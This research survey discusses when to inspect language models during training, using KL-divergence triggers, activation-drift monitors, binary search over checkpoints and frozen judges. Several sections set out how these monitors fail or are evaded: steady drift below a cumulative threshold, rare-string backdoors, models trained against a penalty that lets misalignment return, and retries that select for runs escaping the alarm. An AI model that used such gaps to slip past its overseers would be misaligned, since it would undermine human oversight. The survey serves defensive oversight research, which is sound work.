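*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) proposes recording a model's state whenever its outputs on a fixed set of inputs have changed by a chosen amount, measured by KL divergence. In a 500-step simulation, this rule produced no records for a frozen model, 29 for a slowly changing one and 128 for a fast-changing one. The rule therefore makes records more often when a model changes faster, but the simulated model had only 24 weights, so the result doesn't show that the rule catches faults in a language model.

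Nagaraj gives two versions of the rule: one adds up the KL of every step, and the other measures the KL between the current model and the last one recorded. An overseer needs the second, because small steps in the same direction produce a total KL much larger than the sum of the KLs of the individual steps.

A known inequality helps with choosing the threshold. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses it to limit how much the share of answers that a judge calls unsafe can change:

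$$|\text{change in unsafe rate}| \le \sqrt{\frac{D_{KL}}{2}}$$

A KL of 0.02 nats limits the change to at most 10 percentage points. This bound uses the KL of whole answers, which grows with length. At 0.08 nats per token, a 50-token answer has a KL of about 4 nats, which is too large for the bound to limit the change. The bound also applies only to the prompts used to measure KL. The KL values in that paper's training logs were small, but they were measured with a different prompt format, so they don't limit the change in plain chat.

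KL also doesn't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment made up about 3% of the total change in behaviour and was the last to degrade. Changes in style would therefore set off most inspections. In Yuan's preference-tuning runs, KL from the starting model rose from 0.022 to 0.083 nats per token and then levelled off, while the model's preference for the better answers kept growing. A trigger based on that KL would have missed the later change.

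### Activation drift and predicted probe failure

The best-tested trigger for oversight is a change in the model's activations. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found directions in a model's activations for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. They then used a small statistical model, fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from those seven measurements.

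On 468 checkpoints from unseen datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where the model's answers became misaligned.

The amount of drift alone would not have been enough to judge how misaligned a model was. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The full set of seven measurements could distinguish them. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a LoRA, drift reached its full size by step 10, so its size no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

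Direction also matters for changes in weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tried to tell harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones using only the change in weights. The length of the change gave an AUC of 0.71, while comparing its direction with those of known harmful and harmless fine-tunes gave 0.91. They tested finished fine-tunes, so using the method to time inspections during a run is only a proposal.

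An overseer could also inspect when one of its probes has probably stopped working. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by their risk of failure before anyone retested them, using facts such as the kind of update, the layer and how well the probe originally worked. When only 30% of the probes could be retested, choosing them by this ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did. Duan recommends using the ranking to decide which probes to check first, not to certify that a probe still works. The predictor uses the kind of update but not the number of steps, so it can account for a planned fine-tune but not for a sudden change during one.

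### One run under different rules

Suppose a run has 2,000 slow steps, then a jump spread over 20 steps, then another 2,000 slow steps. If the model's behaviour moves steadily in one direction, its KL divergence from the last inspected model grows with the square of the distance moved. This divergence reaches 0.01 nats after 1,000 slow steps or 2 steps of the jump. Activations can change without affecting the outputs, so suppose a trigger based on activations fires after 500 slow steps or 4 steps of the jump.

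| Rule for inspecting | First slow stretch | Jump | Second slow stretch | Total | Largest KL between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 500 steps | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Every 2 steps | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,010 | 0.01 |
| KL of 0.01, measured every step | 2 | 10 | 2 | 14 | 0.01 |
| KL of 0.01, measured every 10 steps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Activation drift, measured every step | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 0.04 |
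| Predicted probe failure, if the jump is planned | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

Inspecting every 500 steps puts all eight inspections in the slow stretches. A fixed schedule would need 2,010 inspections to follow the jump as closely as the KL trigger does with 14. But if the trainer measures KL only every ten steps, the model can change 25 times as much, in KL, before the overseer inspects it. If the whole jump happened in one step, the KL trigger would go off only after the model had changed by a KL of 1.

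A model can also learn a dangerous response to a rare string without changing its KL on ordinary prompts. Nagaraj proves that a measurement with limited precision always leaves some weight changes undetected, and recommends keeping periodic full audits as well. In this example, a limit of 1,000 steps between inspections would add no inspections, since the KL rule already triggers them that often.

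### What a binary search costs

Once an inspection finds a fault, Hubinger's binary search can trace it to a single training step with about 10 more inspections in a run of 1,000 steps, or about 20 in a run of a million.

Storing checkpoints can cost more than inspecting them. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight model take up 14 terabytes, and the optimizer's running averages add more. Saving only every fiftieth checkpoint reduces this to 280 gigabytes and the search to five inspections, but the result is accurate only to within 50 steps.

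Errors also build up over repeated inspections. If each inspection is wrong 5% of the time, ten in a row are all correct only 60% of the time. Running each inspection three times and taking the majority verdict raises that to 93%, provided the errors are independent, but requires 30 inspections in total.

The search also assumes that a fault persists once it appears. It didn't in the runs by Rao and colleagues, where training on risky, then sound, then risky advice, for about 700 steps each, could misalign a model, realign it and misalign it again. An overseer that inspected such a model at step 1,400 could find it realigned and never start a search. An overseer that first inspected it at step 2,100 would find it misaligned and go back to step 1,050. If the model had recovered by then, the search would continue in the second half of the run and trace the fault to the third phase, although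 it had already appeared in the first.

Inspecting a few evenly spaced checkpoints before starting the search would reduce this risk. Logging measurements that take little compute could help choose which checkpoints to inspect, but only if those measurements track the fault. In Rao and colleagues' runs, neither the size of the gradients nor the turns in the LoRA's path reliably coincided with changes in behaviour.

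### Inspecting a jump along a straight line

The trainer can search a jump for a fault by blending the weights from before and after the jump and inspecting the results. Halving the search interval ten times narrows the point where the fault appears to about a thousandth of the jump.

In a similar test, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) moved models by increasing amounts along "safety" and "danger" directions in weight space and scored their answers to harmful questions at each point. Safety mostly changed as expected, but for Llama-2-7B-Chat the safety direction had predictable effects only over about the first 60% of its length, so it makes sense to test several points along the whole line before halving.

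The weights follow the straight line when the jump is an extrapolation, but they may have taken a different route when the jump is a stretch of real training with missing checkpoints. Suppose training moves two weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), and the model misbehaves whenever the first weight exceeds the second by more than 0.5. The model misbehaves for part of the real run, including at (1, 0). On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two weights are always equal, so none of the models checked there would misbehave.

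The line can also cross a region of broken models if its ends lack linear mode connectivity. The overseer might then find a fault that no checkpoint from the real run had. Measuring the loss on ordinary text at each point would help catch this. If the loss at a point is much higher than at both ends, the blending, rather than the training, probably caused the failed inspection.

### Holding a jump until it passes

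A trainer could treat every jump as provisional:

1. Save the checkpoint from before the jump.
2. Jump, then take some ordinary gradient steps, as in re-grounding.
3. Have the overseer inspect the result.
4. If it fails, go back to the saved checkpoint and try a shorter jump.

The gradient steps come before the inspection because a jump can damage a model's general abilities, which would make its answers hard to judge. These steps repair only what the training data covers, so twenty steps on math problems are unlikely to restore a lost tendency to refuse harmful requests.

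Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but apparently not the whole procedure with safety inspections. *STABLE* (2025) tested a gate for models that learn from a series of updates. The gate scales down any update that exceeds a KL budget and rejects it if no size fits. KL grows roughly with the square of an update's length, so an update with a KL of 1.0 would have to shrink to about a fifth of its length to fit a budget of 0.04.

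The averages reported in *STABLE* exclude KL values more than five standard deviations from the median. This keeps a few extreme values from distorting the average, but an overseer should look at the excluded cases first, because they may be where the model has changed most.

### Moving the overseer forward

Each checkpoint that passes can become the overseer for the next stretch of training. This keeps the overseer close to the model in ability and its tools up to date. But only the previous overseer has checked the new one. If the previous overseer missed a fault, the new one has that fault and may be less likely to flag it.

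Small handovers can also add up to a large change. In the example run, the KL trigger leads to 14 handovers, each across a KL of only 0.01. If they all go in the same direction, the last overseer is 14 times as far from the first as any neighbouring pair are from each other, so the KL between them is

$$14^2 \times 0.01 \approx 2$$

The trainer can watch for this by also measuring KL divergence from the original trusted checkpoint and having that checkpoint repeat some of the inspections.

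### Judges from several checkpoints

*Consent-Based RL*, a 2026 forum post, proposes keeping both old and new judges. Before reinforcement learning trains on a record of the model's actions, a frozen copy of the first checkpoint would have to approve it. Later checkpoints would judge the same record. If they disagreed with the first, a person would review the record, and researchers would investigate what had changed at the checkpoint where the verdicts diverged. The post reports no experiments.

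The post's main concern is "ontological drift", in which the model learns concepts that the frozen judge lacks. In its example, a delivery robot drives into a box. The original model sees only a box and approves. The newer model has learned that a person is inside, and training on the approved record teaches it that hitting the box is fine.

A second judge would catch this only if someone had saved a checkpoint after the model learned about the person but before it learned not to mind. The post is more hopeful, predicting that an aligned model would still call the act wrong after training had reinforced it, much as smokers often disapprove of smoking. It also suggests training a copy of the original model to predict what happens in the environment, so that the copy learns the new concepts without being rewarded for exploiting them.

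There is a good argument for keeping a frozen judge despite its limits. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that if a judge's biases stay the same, they cancel out when we compare its ratings of a model before and after a change. The judge will still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots, as in the example of the person in the box.

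Reviewing disagreements could take a lot of human time. If two judges disagreed about 1% of the sessions in an audit the size of *Avalon-M1*'s, people would have to review 100 to 1,000 records in each round.

### Forecasting from the training data

Another check can take place before the model changes. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults.

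Their best forecaster uses a language model to rate how strongly and how broadly the dataset encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines those ratings with how often the fault appeared in earlier fine-tunes and how often the target model already shows it. The forecaster had an AUC of 0.801 on new datasets and on models stronger than those used to build it. Its accuracy was 69.7% on a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%.

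The forecaster's accuracy is high enough to help decide what to inspect closely, but too low for approving a change. The fault appeared in about 22% of the test cases. If the forecaster is equally accurate on cases with and without the fault, then out of 100 cases it would correctly flag about 15, miss 7 and raise 24 false alarms.

The simplest approach for incremental oversight is to ask the current model what training will do to it. Models forecasting their own changes this way had an AUC of 0.448, slightly worse than chance. Leading models that Chen and colleagues prompted directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

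The benchmark covers only supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples and measures faults with multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement learning remains untested. An extrapolated jump uses no new data, so the forecaster would have to read the data from the gradient steps that set the jump's direction.

### Cost

Measuring change takes little work compared with a full inspection. In the example run, the model reads 115 prompts every ten steps, an average of 11.5 per step, and doesn't have to write any answers. Preparing the monitor takes more work. Nghiem and colleagues used 12 fine-tuning runs and 156 scored checkpoints for each model, and they warn that a different training method may require new calibration. Changing the optimizer could therefore mean repeating much of that work.

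*CANARY* (2026) describes an alarm that takes less compute, needing only two passes over unlabelled prompts. When 5% of the training data was harmful, the alarm triggered at the first available checkpoint. It was less reliable on small LoRAs, with an AUC of about 0.83, and its AUC was only 0.66 to 0.73 in Bao and colleagues' comparison.

### False alarms

Frequent measurement also produces more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 2.0%, about 400 readings of a safe run would set off eight unnecessary inspections. Kaplan recommends first comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which shows how much of the apparent change is noise.

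Nagaraj's remedy is to ignore normal fluctuations and add up the excess:

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + \delta_t - \kappa)$$

Here δ is the KL of one step and κ is a high but still normal value for it. The alarm goes off when the total C passes a threshold. In simulation, it raised no false alarms in 150 ordinary runs of 5,000 steps each, and it detected deliberately added drift within seven steps. But if the model drifts steadily with every step below κ, C stays at zero. The alarm therefore suits sudden jumps, and the overseer still needs to measure KL from a fixed checkpoint to catch slow drift.

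### Learning to satisfy the trigger

Any oversight trigger that feeds into the loss pushes the model to avoid setting it off. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized internal features linked to emergent misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with longer training, even with the penalty still in place.

Keeping the trigger out of the loss removes that direct pressure, but repeated retries can still select for runs that evade the alarm. Suppose a trainer goes back and retries whenever the alarm sounds, and each faulty run has a 5% chance of not setting it off. After 20 attempts with the same bad data, the chance that at least one faulty run has gone undetected is 64%. The trainer should therefore fix the cause before retrying and count repeated alarms as evidence against the final model.

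A trigger can also miss a change in a model that was never trained to evade it. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose, in line with its activations. A trigger based on answers should therefore test the model with reasoning on and off. Nagaraj adds that an auditor should keep some test prompts secret so a developer can't tune the model to them.
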